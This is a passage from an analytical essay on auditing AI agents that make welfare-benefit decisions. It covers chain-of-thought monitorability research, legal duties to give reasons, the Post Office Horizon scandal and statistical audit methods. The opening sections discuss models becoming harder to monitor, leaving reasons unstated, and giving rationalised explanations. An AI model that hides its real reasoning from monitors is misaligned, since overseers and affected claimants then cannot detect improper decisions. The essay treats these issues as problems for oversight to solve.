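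Later in 2025, researchers from several leading AI companies and institutes described visible reasoning as a new but fragile opportunity for oversight in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). Part of their case was that models need to write out their working on hard enough problems, because the text serves as a kind of memory. This offers limited reassurance to an overseer of benefit decisions, because an agent could probably weigh an address, fourteen payments and a letter from a sister without writing anything down.

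Much of the research since then measures monitorability, or how well someone reading a model's reasoning can detect particular features of its behaviour. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced 13 evaluations across 24 test environments. Some change the model's situation, much as removing the fraud flag does, and check whether its reasoning reveals the effect. Others check whether the reasoning reveals which method the model used or whether its output has a given property.

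The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores these tests by multiplying two rates: how often the monitor detects the behaviour when it is present, and how often it correctly reports its absence. A monitor that detected 80% of the decisions swayed by the flag and cleared 90% of the others would score 0.72, while one that reported the flag's influence in every decision would score zero. In the paper's experiments, monitoring the reasoning worked better than monitoring actions alone, and leading models were "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable". Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

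Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of these datasets and the code for the score in April 2026 (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*), so outside auditors can run many of the tests themselves. The auditors would still need to write their own tests for benefit cases, because a model that reveals its reasoning well on programming tasks might not do so when it judges a relationship.

More recent results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reports that models could do more without written reasoning if they were better at predicting text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over what their written reasoning shows.

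Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that together they suggest models become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. The business outlet Inc. Russia reports that the work covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. However, it also reports that in separate tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no more successful at avoiding monitoring. A model's ability to leave out a reason is not evidence that it did so in a particular case.

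*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post by draganover (2026) on the forum LessWrong, gathers further evidence that models that predict text better are also better at this. It asks all the leading companies to publish how closely the two abilities are related in their own models.

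Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This stage improved monitorability in all three models they tested whose reasoning had deliberately been made harder to monitor. In models that had not been altered this way, it made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning.

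This is promising, but an overseer needs more than reasoning that predicts the answer. The reasoning "The payments show shared finances, so he is her partner" perfectly predicts a finding of "partner", even if the fraud flag produced that finding. An agency that buys a model trained this way should still remove the flag and check whether the finding changes.

Agencies could also ask suppliers for regular measurements. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work, with an indicator for each. When several indicators show a problem, the earliest broken condition is where monitoring first failed. An agency could use these measurements to choose a model and to detect when an update has made the reasoning less useful, but a tribunal could not use them to decide whether the reasons in one claimant's letter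 are true.

### Officials rationalise too

An agency might reply that this holds software to a standard that people do not meet. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. The shoppers gave reasons such as the quality of the knit, and none mentioned position, so they would have failed the faithfulness test. They were not officials applying the law, but it would be surprising if officials were immune.

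Officials' stated reasons may not be their actual reasons. For example, Salem points out in The Regulatory Review that the US Environmental Protection Agency might let economic costs influence its air quality standards, consciously or not, although the Clean Air Act forbids it. Courts nevertheless accept officials' reasons most of the time, relying on procedure to keep officials honest. By the same logic, an overseer should accept a model's reasons if they are coherent and fit the evidence.

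Salem answers that courts make this compromise with people because they have no alternative, whereas an agency can choose not to use AI. This is a fair point about whether to adopt a system, though it would be more persuasive if the officials the system replaced gave reliable explanations. Leis objects in *Judicial Review of Commissioner HAL 9000* (2023) that courts cannot evaluate an AI adjudicator's reasoning the way they now review administrative law judges' decisions, and proposes developing a separate standard for the AI's findings of fact.

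People also face consequences for giving false reasons. An official who testifies under oath that the fraud flag played no part in a decision, knowing that it did, risks being prosecuted for perjury and losing their career. Neither penalty applies to a model, so putting it under oath would accomplish nothing.

Court proceedings sometimes expose a false reason. In 2019 the US Supreme Court found the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census contrived and sent the matter back. The commerce secretary had claimed that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights law. Internal documents and officials' testimony showed that he had wanted the question from early on and that his staff had looked for another department to request it.

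An oath discourages lying but does little about sincere mistakes. The shoppers would probably have sworn that they chose the stockings for their quality. If an official distrusts a claimant because of a flag but honestly believes the payments settled the matter, cross-examination will not expose the mistake unless other evidence reveals it. Many errors in a model's explanations resemble this kind of mistake more than perjury.

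If the department has kept what is needed to run a model, an overseer can remove a piece of information from a case and have the model decide it again a hundred times, which is impossible with an official who has already seen that information. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) suggests that research on the inner workings of models may eventually allow other checks that are impossible with human administrators, though Caputo treats this as speculative. When a case depends on whether the agent relied on something improper, the overseer can already require the department to run the agent with and without it, and give the agent's own account little weight until the department has done so.

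### What EU law requires companies and agencies to explain

EU data protection law already requires an explanation of what actually happened, at least for some automated decisions. In the leading case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, notes that her credit score was good.

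Article 15 of the GDPR entitled CK to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in her score. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court held in 2019 that this explanation did not allow her to understand her score. The company disclosed nothing further, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, so CK went back to court.

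The Vienna court that heard her challenge appointed an expert to determine what information she would need. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025) records that the expert's list included the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check that this information was accurate, the company would also have to list other scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. If people with similar data had received very different scores, the stated formula could not fully explain how the company calculated them.

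The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over an algorithm is not enough. According to the court's press release, it may be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

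Explaining a decision by showing how the score would change if an input were different is close to the faithfulness test, and it would produce a better letter to the claimant than most feature scores do. She could learn from it that without the shared address her score would have been 0.40, well below the 0.80 at which the department stops payments. She would then know that correcting the address record could settle the matter.

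The words "actually applied" also matter for language models. The judgment does not deal with them, but a fluent paragraph about the payments would not seem to satisfy it if the fraud flag had produced the finding. The department would need to test the agent before it could safely send the agent's own reasons as the explanation. (British courts are not bound by the ruling, though they may take it into account.)

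Trade secrets do not automatically defeat the right. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that if a company believes the information contains a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or court, which then balances the competing interests. The CJEU rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A supplier could therefore have to show its scoring method to a court even if the claimant never sees all of it.

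This GDPR right mainly concerns decisions made solely by automated means, a category the CJEU reads fairly broadly. In 2023 the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score. But if an official seriously examines the agent's recommendation before signing it, the right may not cover the claimant.

Article 86 of the AI Act could help her then, because it covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, even when a person takes part in them. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the organisation using the system must provide the explanation, while the supplier's job is to give it the information it needs. The right to an explanation applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and EU law does not already provide the same right. It does not extend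 to safety components in critical infrastructure such as water and electricity.

The explanation must be clear and meaningful, but it need only cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A benefits agency might argue that it had complied by writing that the system flagged a possible partner, an official agreed, and the payments were the main evidence. This does not explain why the system flagged a partner. A court could read "meaningful" more demandingly, as the CJEU did with the same word in the GDPR, and there is a good case for doing so. Even an honest official cannot explain the decision if they do not know that the flag influenced it.

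It is also unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. The postponement of the high-risk duties covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns against assuming that every deadline moved. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026. An agency could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027, because the rules defining a high-risk system are among those postponed. This dispute does not affect the GDPR right, which people who receive fully automated decisions can use now.

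## What an audit can and cannot do without a record

In the eighteenth century, an English magistrate who convicted someone without a jury had to record the charge, the verdict and what each witness said, as nearly as possible in the witness's own words. The King's Bench quashed the conviction if the record lacked anything needed to support it, as Lord Justice Denning recounted in *Shaw*, the Court of Appeal case about the hospital clerk's compensation. *Certiorari*, a 1964 article in the Melbourne University Law Review, gives the example of a man convicted of selling bread within 24 hours of baking it. The recorded evidence showed that he had delivered the bread to somebody but not that he had sold it, and the judges upheld his objection.

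This strictness also led judges to quash many convictions over paperwork errors. Parliament responded in 1848 with Jervis's Acts, which gave magistrates a short standard form of conviction that left out the evidence. The bread seller's record on that form would have stated little more than his offence and sentence, so the judges could not have seen that nobody had proved a sale.

In 1922, Lord Sumner explained in *Rex v Nat Bell Liquors Ltd*, an appeal from Alberta to the Privy Council in London, that the 1848 reform had not changed the law of review. An error was still an error, but the reform had removed "nearly all opportunity for its detection", because the record now had "the inscrutable face of a sphinx". An overseer has much the same difficulty detecting errors when an automated system leaves behind only a database entry reading "partner: yes".

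### Five ways a record can be missing

The overseer's chances of finding an error depend on what is missing and why.

- Nobody created the record. For example, the department never set up the agent to log which documents it opened.
- Nobody kept it. The department deletes logs after 30 days, and the claimant complains after 60. Records can also disappear by accident. A bug in the computer systems of the courts service in England and Wales caused evidence to vanish, or to appear to, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*.
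- Somebody has it but keeps it secret, as when a supplier refuses to disclose the agent's instructions.
- The overseer has it but can't understand it. The billions of numbers inside a language model are a complete description of the model, but nobody can read a reason for a decision from them.
- The written record survives, but nobody can run the system again because the supplier has changed or retired the model.

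The table shows which errors an overseer could still find in each situation, given the decision letter and any documents the claimant can supply.

| Record | Wrong rule | Ignored evidence | Unsupported finding | Absurd outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never created | If the program or its instructions survive | Rarely | If the overseer can rebuild the case file | Yes |
| Not kept | If the instructions or a backup survive | If a backup survives | If a backup survives or the overseer can rebuild the file | Yes |
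| Secret | After disclosure | After disclosure | Yes, if only the software is secret | Yes |
| Unintelligible | Sometimes, by testing | Sometimes, by testing | Yes, if the case file is readable | Yes |
| Impossible to replay | Yes, if the instructions survive | Partly: a log shows what the system opened, not what made a difference | Yes | Yes |

The overseer can detect an absurd outcome in every row because this requires only the outcome and the true facts. Proof that the man is the claimant's father would be enough.

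Ignoring evidence is the hardest error to find. Without a log, an auditor can't tell whether the agent never opened the sister's letter or read it and rejected it. An unsupported finding is easier to identify, because an auditor can apply the evidence-sufficiency test with only the evidence. A department that will keep only one thing should therefore keep a copy of the case file as it stood on the day of the decision.

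### Asking, rerunning and starting again

Suppose the department can produce only the letter stopping the claimant's benefit and the entry "partner: yes". The overseer will learn more by asking for material that already existed, such as the agent's instructions, its version number, and the list of databases it could search, than by asking the department why it stopped the benefit. Asking why is easier, but nobody remembers deciding the case, and as Brandes points out, a reader can't tell an accurate record written later from a rationalisation.

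This kind of background material was important in *Vavilov*. The letter cancelling Alexander Vavilov's citizenship certificate did not analyse the exception it relied on. But the official seemed to have based her decision on a junior analyst's 12-page report that did analyse it, so the Supreme Court of Canada had some reasoning to examine. The Court noted that the wider record often shows why a body acted even if nobody wrote formal reasons. For instance, judges usually work out the reasons for a town's bylaw from the council's debates and policy statements. An agent's standing instructions can be just as useful. If they included a rule to treat regular transfers between two adults as evidence that the two are a couple, the overseer has probably found part of the reason for the decision.

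The overseer could also run the system again. For a rule-based program, a rerun is usually conclusive if the original version and data are still available, but a language-model agent may not reproduce its original decision.

- The model normally chooses each piece of text partly at random, so two runs on the same file can diverge. Turning this randomness off helps, but small rounding differences can remain, depending on the hardware and on what else the computer is processing.
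- The supplier may have updated the model, sometimes without changing its name.
- The department may have rewritten the agent's instructions.
- The evidence may be different. If the agent searches live databases and the man has since moved out, it will no longer find a shared address.

Rerunning the case can still be informative if the original file, instructions and model survive. If the system finds that the claimant has a partner in only 60 of 100 runs, she lost her benefit partly by chance, and the department should have a person decide the case. If it finds a partner in all 100, the decision was typical of the system, though it may still be wrong.

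If the supplier has retired the model, an auditor who runs its successor is testing a different model. The successor might classify the man as a lodger because it is more accurate, or only because it gives the sister's letter more weight. If it reaches the same decision as the original, both may be wrong. In either case, its reasoning does not show why the original model decided as it did. An agency can avoid some of these problems by requiring its supplier to keep each version of a model available until the time for appeals has passed.

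In our example, nobody kept the file. The department could retrieve the address and bank records again, but it may no longer have the sister's letter. Running the agent without the letter could repeat the mistake the overseer is trying to find.

The only way left for the overseer to find out whether the claimant has a partner is to gather new evidence, such as another statement from the sister, and decide the case again. This does not require knowing what the agent did, but an overseer limited to unreasonableness review may have no power to do it, and some evidence cannot be replaced. If the agent interviewed the claimant by telephone and the department deleted the recording, somebody can interview her again, but she now knows which answers matter. The new decision also will not show why the old one was wrong, so the agent may keep making the same mistake with other people.

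### Holding the gap against the decider

An overseer could instead treat the missing record as evidence against the department. English judges disagreed about this in 1959 in *Baldwin and Francis*, a patent case that *Certiorari* discusses. An examiner had found that a new electrical device would infringe one part of an existing patent, part D. The appeal tribunal reversed him, but its reasons dealt only with part B. Lord Reid thought that leaving out reasons was an error only if the tribunal had a duty to give all of them. Denning, by then Lord Denning, was willing to infer that the tribunal had overlooked part D. He presumed that a tribunal that gives one reason for its decision did not have a better one in mind. (He still refused to quash the decision, as a matter of discretion.)

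Denning's inference would help the claimant if the agent had written a page about the payments without mentioning her sister's letter. It is much weaker when the only record is "partner: yes", because an entry that short omits even the evidence the agent considered.

In the United States Supreme Court case *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), an expert had based her job figures on her own confidential surveys and would not share the surveys. Michael Biestek's lawyer suggested removing her clients' names, but the administrative judge would not require her to produce the surveys in any form. The judge relied on her figures in refusing Biestek benefits from October 2009 to May 2013.

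Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, accepted that a refusal to share data can count against an expert. To show that it need not always disqualify the testimony, she imagined an expert with excellent credentials who uses a well-accepted method, answers every question, and says nothing that the other evidence contradicts. If such an expert's testimony would be sufficient when nobody asked for the data, it is hard to see why refusing a request for it should make the testimony insufficient. But if an expert has no good reason for secrecy and little else suggests that she is reliable, the refusal may make her testimony insufficient.

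Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Ginsburg, thought Biestek's case was of that second sort. The agency had to prove that the jobs existed. The public statistics the expert also cited were not specific enough to produce her numbers, which for all anyone could tell had come "out of a hat". Justice Sotomayor, who dissented separately, would have let an expert with a legitimate reason withhold the data if she described it and her methods in detail. The majority did not address Gorsuch's argument that the evidence in this case was insufficient, because Biestek had asked the Court only for a general rule.

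Kagan's approach works quite well for a secret statistical model. A department could support a score of 0.87 with results from independent tests, a good reason for the secrecy, and a chance for the overseer to submit test files and see how the score changes. If it offers none of these, its refusal to disclose the model should count heavily against the score. The overseer should also ask whether a court or regulator could inspect the model in private, since private inspection would remove most good reasons for withholding it.

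How strongly a missing record suggests a mistake depends on why it is missing. If a server failure destroys records at random, a missing record is no evidence of a mistake. Suppose instead that a department makes 1,000 decisions, of which 870 are right and 130 wrong. It fails to produce records for 10% of the right decisions and 40% of the wrong ones, perhaps because staff discard embarrassing files. Records are then missing for 87 right decisions and 52 wrong ones, so a decision without a record is only 63% likely to be right, compared with 87% for all decisions. An overseer could estimate these rates by investigating a random sample of cases with and without records.

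### Annulling the decision

When a tribunal sent the King's Bench an incomplete record, the judges could order it to complete the record or could quash its decision. Denning recounted in *Shaw* that the judges once jailed an entire body of sea-wall commissioners for refusing to send their record. Ordering a supplier to complete its record helps only if the supplier kept the missing log.

A Canadian decision without reasons can survive if the law did not require any, though annulment is the obvious remedy. Canada Regulatory Review describes a Manitoba case in which a minister gave no official reasons. The judge looked at the record, asked whether the province had acted unreasonably, and upheld the decision.

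Annulling the decision to stop our claimant's benefit would not establish whether she has a partner, and the same agent might stop the benefit again. In *Vavilov*, the judges warned against an "endless merry-go-round" of reviews and reconsiderations, and they did not send Vavilov's case back. When deciding whether to send a case back, a court may consider delay, cost, urgency, and whether the decision-maker has had a genuine opportunity to deal with the issue.

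A sensible approach to the benefit case would be to send it back once and order the department to preserve the evidence and reasons this time. The overseer should restore the payments in the meantime if it has the power to do so. If the department returns with another bare entry, the overseer should decide the case itself if it has that power.

### "No record, so no deference"

Some people would go further and refuse to defer to any decision that lacks a record. The argument has three premises:

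1. An overseer should defer only if the decider has shown that it considered the case properly.
2. Without a record, the overseer can't tell whether it did.
3. The decider controls whether there is a record, so it should bear the consequences if there is none.

The department's power to decide claims is no evidence that anybody considered this particular claim. A decider should therefore still have to earn deference, even though the legislature has already chosen who decides.

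A stronger objection is that if tests show a system is usually right, an overseer has some reason to trust its decision even without knowing how it was reached. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time when its file is complete and 60% of the time when a document is missing, and one file in five is incomplete. Its overall accuracy is 84%. An overseer who is right 80% of the time on either kind of file, using no new evidence, would lower accuracy by deciding every case again. With a record of what the system read, the overseer could defer on the complete files and decide the incomplete ones. This would raise accuracy to 88%, preventing 40 mistakes in every 1,000 cases. Without the record, the most accurate policy is to defer to the system every time, unless the overseer can obtain new evidence.

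Even without a record, an overseer can often learn something about what happened. The analyst's report in *Vavilov* and an agent's surviving instructions can reveal a good deal. But Paul Daly warns in *The Vavilov Framework II*, on Administrative Law Matters, that missing or sparse reasons may invite judges to focus on the outcome and replace the decider's judgment with their own. To avoid this, an overseer should say whether it is deciding the case again or only checking whether the outcome was reasonable.

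A decider may lose records through no fault of its own, which complicates the question of who should bear the consequences. Mondaq's *The Dangers Of Speculation And Optimistic Guesswork* discusses a 2026 English case in which Prince Harry and six others accused a newspaper publisher of obtaining private information unlawfully. Documents had been lost or destroyed for legitimate reasons over the years, but the judge still required the claimants to prove each incident, and they lost. Those claimants, however, were accusing a private company of serious wrongdoing that dated back many years. A benefits department that stops somebody's income, by contrast, knows at the time that the person may appeal, and it can keep the file for a few months at little cost.

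Leniency towards a decider that gives no reasons can also reward it for withholding them. LexisNexis' *Judicial review* notes that a Canadian court may sometimes uphold a decision that came with no reasons. In *Nat Bell*, Sumner observed that magistrates who wrote more than they had to could be condemned "out of their own mouths". If giving no reasons were safer, a cautious department would tell its supplier to turn off the logs.

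Even if all three premises are true, they don't show that the claimant should win. Suppose the server failure destroyed the records of all 1,000 decisions. Reversing them all permanently would restore payments to 870 people who have partners as well as to the 130 who do not. It would be better to make the department prove its case again with fresh evidence. An overseer who refuses to defer still has to find out whether the man is a lodger.

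### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

English criminal courts have almost the opposite rule. They presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Post Office scandal showed how much damage this presumption can do when the defendant can't see the records.

From around 2000, Post Office branches did their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. The self-employed subpostmasters who ran many branches had to make good any shortfall. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often treated it as proof of a real loss and prosecuted the subpostmaster for theft, fraud or false accounting. Solicitors Journal puts the number of convictions at more than 700. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs that could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely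 without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

A shortfall figure does not show what caused the shortfall. Suppose a subpostmaster moves £3,000 from one till to another and a bug records the transfer into the second till twice. The branch appears to be £3,000 short, although no money is missing. A detailed transaction log could show two identical entries a moment apart, and a log of known errors could show that the same thing had happened at other branches. Fujitsu held transaction data and a log of known errors, but a subpostmaster looking at the screen could see neither the bug nor the reports of it from other branches.

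The logs would have given many defendants a reason to doubt the total, but they would not have been enough in every case, because Fujitsu wrote them and its staff could alter the accounts. For some shortfalls, a court would also have needed records from outside Horizon, such as receipts for cash deliveries or the banks' records of the same transactions.

Until 2000, prosecutors had to prove that a computer was operating properly before they could use a document it had produced. Parliament repealed this requirement, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, and the courts went back to presuming that computers operate properly. Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office had lobbied for the repeal.

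A defendant can in theory rebut the presumption, but only with evidence of a fault. In the Horizon cases, Fujitsu and the Post Office held that evidence and were reluctant to share it. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was to blame. Few people facing a disputed shortfall could afford to match that spending. Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions together in 2024.

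In January 2025, the government asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* says a change could help defendants question computer evidence and make prosecutors do more to show that it is sound. It also warns that requiring proof that every device works could slow trials, and suggests treating ordinary text messages differently from evidence generated by software. The concern about delay is reasonable, since the average fraud case involves over four million documents, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*.

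The ministry also argues that the Post Office convictions resulted from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that no change to the presumption would stop people from misleading a court. That is true, but a prosecutor who has to prove that a system is reliable must at least look for its faults, and would have to do more than stay quiet to conceal them.

The call for evidence closed on 15 April 2025, according to one submission, *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (Mason, 2025). In September 2026, the official page still described it as a "closed call for evidence", the label the government's website uses before the government publishes a response. The presumption therefore still appears to be in force.

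Probable Futures, an academic project on AI in criminal justice, argues that both the presumption and the old section 69 are out of date because many newer systems produce probabilities. Presuming that the computer worked makes some sense for a bank's record that £450 moved between two accounts. It helps little with a score of 0.87, because a model can work exactly as its developers intended and still be wrong about 13 people in every 100. An overseer of benefit decisions might provisionally accept that the payments took place, but it should require the department to prove that those payments make the man a partner.

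The benefits department prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters over alleged benefit fraud, with the Post Office's support. Its reviews of those prosecutions were still delayed in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

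## Auditing the system instead of the single decision

A system-level audit examines how a system performs over many cases, instead of the reasoning in one case. A subpostmaster with one unexplained shortfall could rarely prove that Horizon was to blame, but someone comparing hundreds of branches might have noticed the same fault recurring. In the benefit example, an auditor could find out how often the system is wrong about partners and which claimants this tends to affect, but the audit wouldn't establish whether our claimant's lodger is her partner.

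*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) distinguishes audits in which the developer cooperates from adversarial ones, in which outsiders test a system without seeing its data, parameters or documentation. It also separates technical audits, which measure qualities such as accuracy, from legal audits, which check compliance with regulations. A benefits auditor needs to do both, because a system can consistently apply the wrong definition of a couple.

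### What "98% accurate" can mean

Suppose an audit finds that the system is right about 98% of claimants. For every 10,000 claimants, the results might look like this:

| | Has a partner | Single | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System found a partner | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |
| System found no partner | 70 | 8,930 | 9,000 |
| Total | 940 | 9,060 | 10,000 |

The system is wrong about 200 people, but its average accuracy looks high because most claimants are single and easy to classify. A program that classified every claimant as single would be 90.6% accurate.

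*Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, by Williams, explains several other measures an auditor can use, with the example of a system that picks out pictures of suns. For the system that looks for couples, sensitivity is the share of real couples it finds, which is 870 out of 940, or 93%. Specificity is the share of single people it correctly leaves alone, or 98.6%. Precision is the share of "partner" findings that are right, or 87%. Williams points out that the best measure depends on which errors are most serious. In cancer screening, for instance, a missed tumour may be worse than a false alarm.

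Precision is the most useful figure for people whose payments the department has stopped. The system classifies 98% of all claimants correctly, but 13% of the people it finds to have a partner do not have one.

Even precision is an average, so it can hide errors concentrated in one group. Suppose 120 of the 9,060 single people have lodgers who pay by bank transfer, and the system wrongly concludes that 114 of them have partners. The system is wrong about 95% of this group but still 98% accurate overall.

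Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Assessing Automated Administration* that public administrators should ask whether an AI tool does better than the people it would replace. If officials were 95% accurate, they would make 500 mistakes per 10,000 claimants, 300 more than the system would. That is a strong reason to use the system. But if the officials' mistakes were spread across all sorts of claimants and the system's fall mainly on people with lodgers, that group could be much worse off.

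### How many cases to check

Suppose an auditor investigates 300 randomly chosen cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a note for surgeons, recommends a shortcut called the rule of three, which the statistician Hanley published in 1983. After n cases without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about three divided by n. With only 30 error-free cases, the auditor could rule out only error rates above about 10%.

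An error rate just below 1% could still mean almost 10,000 wrong decisions in a million. The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every error. An auditor who catches 60% of errors and finds none in 300 cases can conclude only that the rate is below about 1.7%.

Measuring an error rate takes more cases than showing that it is low. The usual formula for the sample size, at 95% confidence, is

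n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²,

where p is the expected error rate and m is the margin of error. To estimate a rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, the auditor needs 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0001, or about 1,825 cases. Halving the margin would take four times as many. The number hardly depends on how many decisions the department makes, so 1,825 cases would do for 100,000 claims or for ten million.

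A random sample of all claimants is a poor way to find the problem with lodgers. In a sample of 300, the auditor would expect to find only three or four single people with lodgers, and about six errors of all kinds. If the auditor instead drew 300 cases from the "partner" findings, the pattern would be hard to miss, because about 39 of the findings would be wrong and 34 of those would involve lodgers.

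Auditors can also compare groups that the department already records. Counsel reports that the benefits department's own fairness analyses of a model that checks requests for advance payments found statistically significant disparities by age, reported illness, nationality and couple status. A disparity may have an innocent explanation, so the auditor still has to check whether the model makes more mistakes about one group than another. That comparison is impossible if the data have no field for the group. For example, a system that uses only addresses and bank transfers doesn't record who has a lodger, so the auditor has to investigate to find out.

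### What counts as an error

To count errors, an auditor needs to know the right answers. The easiest method is to compare the system's findings with officials' past decisions, but if the system has learned the officials' mistakes about lodgers, the auditor will count those mistakes as correct.

Asking whether each finding was reasonable is no better, as the veterans' board showed when it reported 94% accuracy. Suppose 100 of the 130 wrong "partner" findings were reasonable given the evidence on file. An auditor using this test would count only the other 30 as errors and report that 3% of the "partner" findings were wrong, when the true figure was 13%.

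The auditor therefore has to decide the sampled cases again, with new evidence where necessary, as the American unemployment and food assistance programmes do. Even an overseer who defers to the system in ordinary appeals needs to do this in an audit, because otherwise nobody knows whether that deference is justified.

The auditor can be wrong too. If the system is wrong in 2% of cases and the auditor, independently, in 5%, nearly three-quarters of their disagreements will come from the auditor's mistakes. The more accurate a system becomes, the more careful its auditor has to be. A second investigator should look at every disagreement before anyone counts it as the system's error.

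### Caputo's dossier and change trigger

Caputo makes the most detailed proposal for building such audits into the law, focusing on American federal agencies. He argues that government needs expertise to deal with complex problems, but that this expertise makes government decisions hard for courts, Congress and the public to understand. The usual response has been to add more procedure. In his example, an agency recently took three years and had to process 700,000 comments to change one number in an air quality standard. He wants the law to let government stay complex, as long as others can audit it.

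His first proposal is a "Model and System Dossier". An agency would have to add one to its administrative record whenever it adopts an AI system that it will rely on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would cover at least these subjects:

- what the system does, whether it decides or advises, and whether officials actually use their power to disagree with it;
- where its data come from, and any known gaps;
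- how well it performs, measured separately for different groups and kinds of case;
- how testers tried to make it fail, and why the agency went ahead despite any weakness it couldn't fix;
- how the agency will monitor it, and what results will trigger a review;
- what explanations it can give for individual decisions, and their known limitations;
- a log of changes to the model, its data and the surrounding software;
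- who owns it, who can authorise changes, and who deals with problems;
- what the supplier's contract allows the agency and others to see.

The amount of detail in the dossier would depend on the stakes, so a system that recommends refusing disability benefits would need much more documentation than one that sorts the post. People could challenge an agency's decision in court by pointing to deficiencies in the dossier, such as a missing test. The agency would still need a record of each decision, because the same dossier would serve for every claimant and contain nothing about our claimant's lodger.

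Caputo's second proposal would require an agency to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects after any "material" change to its model. This would be quicker than the full public consultation that American agencies usually hold on a new rule. If the department retrains its model and the share of claimants found to have partners rises from 10% to 14%, it has in effect changed the rule, even if the regulations stay the same. Caputo lists four signs of a material change: different outcomes, different reasons for them, different effects on particular groups, and a different kind of model.

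Outcomes alone would be an inadequate trigger, because an update might wrongly stop payments to 50 people with lodgers and correctly restore them to 50 others, leaving the total unchanged. To detect this, the department could keep the 1,825 cases that the auditor investigated and run the old and new versions on all of them. If the findings differ in 3% of cases, someone has to look at only about 55 files, and the investigators have already established the facts. The department would need to replace old cases regularly and keep the cases from the developers, who might otherwise tune the model to pass.

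The legal basis for the trigger is less certain. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court barred judges from demanding more procedure than the Administrative Procedure Act requires when an agency changes its interpretation of a rule. Caputo replies that a material model change amends the rule itself, so the Act's existing requirements apply. That seems right if the agency adopted the model through a formal rule. If the agency used the model only as internal guidance, a court might disagree.

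### Deference to audit

Under the third proposal, "deference to audit", courts would presume that the technical parts of an agency's decision were reasonable if the agency had produced the dossier, tested and monitored its system, and obtained independent verification that it met the required standards. Otherwise, courts would review the decision more sceptically. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed, but not simply by asserting that AI is untrustworthy.

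Caputo argues for this because judges can check whether an agency followed a testing procedure, but they can't evaluate a model directly, and asking the agency to explain the model's output invites rationalisations. The presumption would also give agencies a reason to pay for tests instead of writing defensively in case of a lawsuit, and one good audit could support thousands of decisions.

Auditing the system works only if the audit is good. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) shows how an audit can satisfy a standard without achieving the standard's purpose. The paper examines software that American crime laboratories use to compare a suspect's DNA with mixed samples from a crime scene. A 2020 standard, ASB 018, covers the tests each laboratory must carry out before using the software on real cases. Jin and colleagues read five laboratory reports and concluded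 that all could count as compliant, although they fell short of the standard's goals at every stage.

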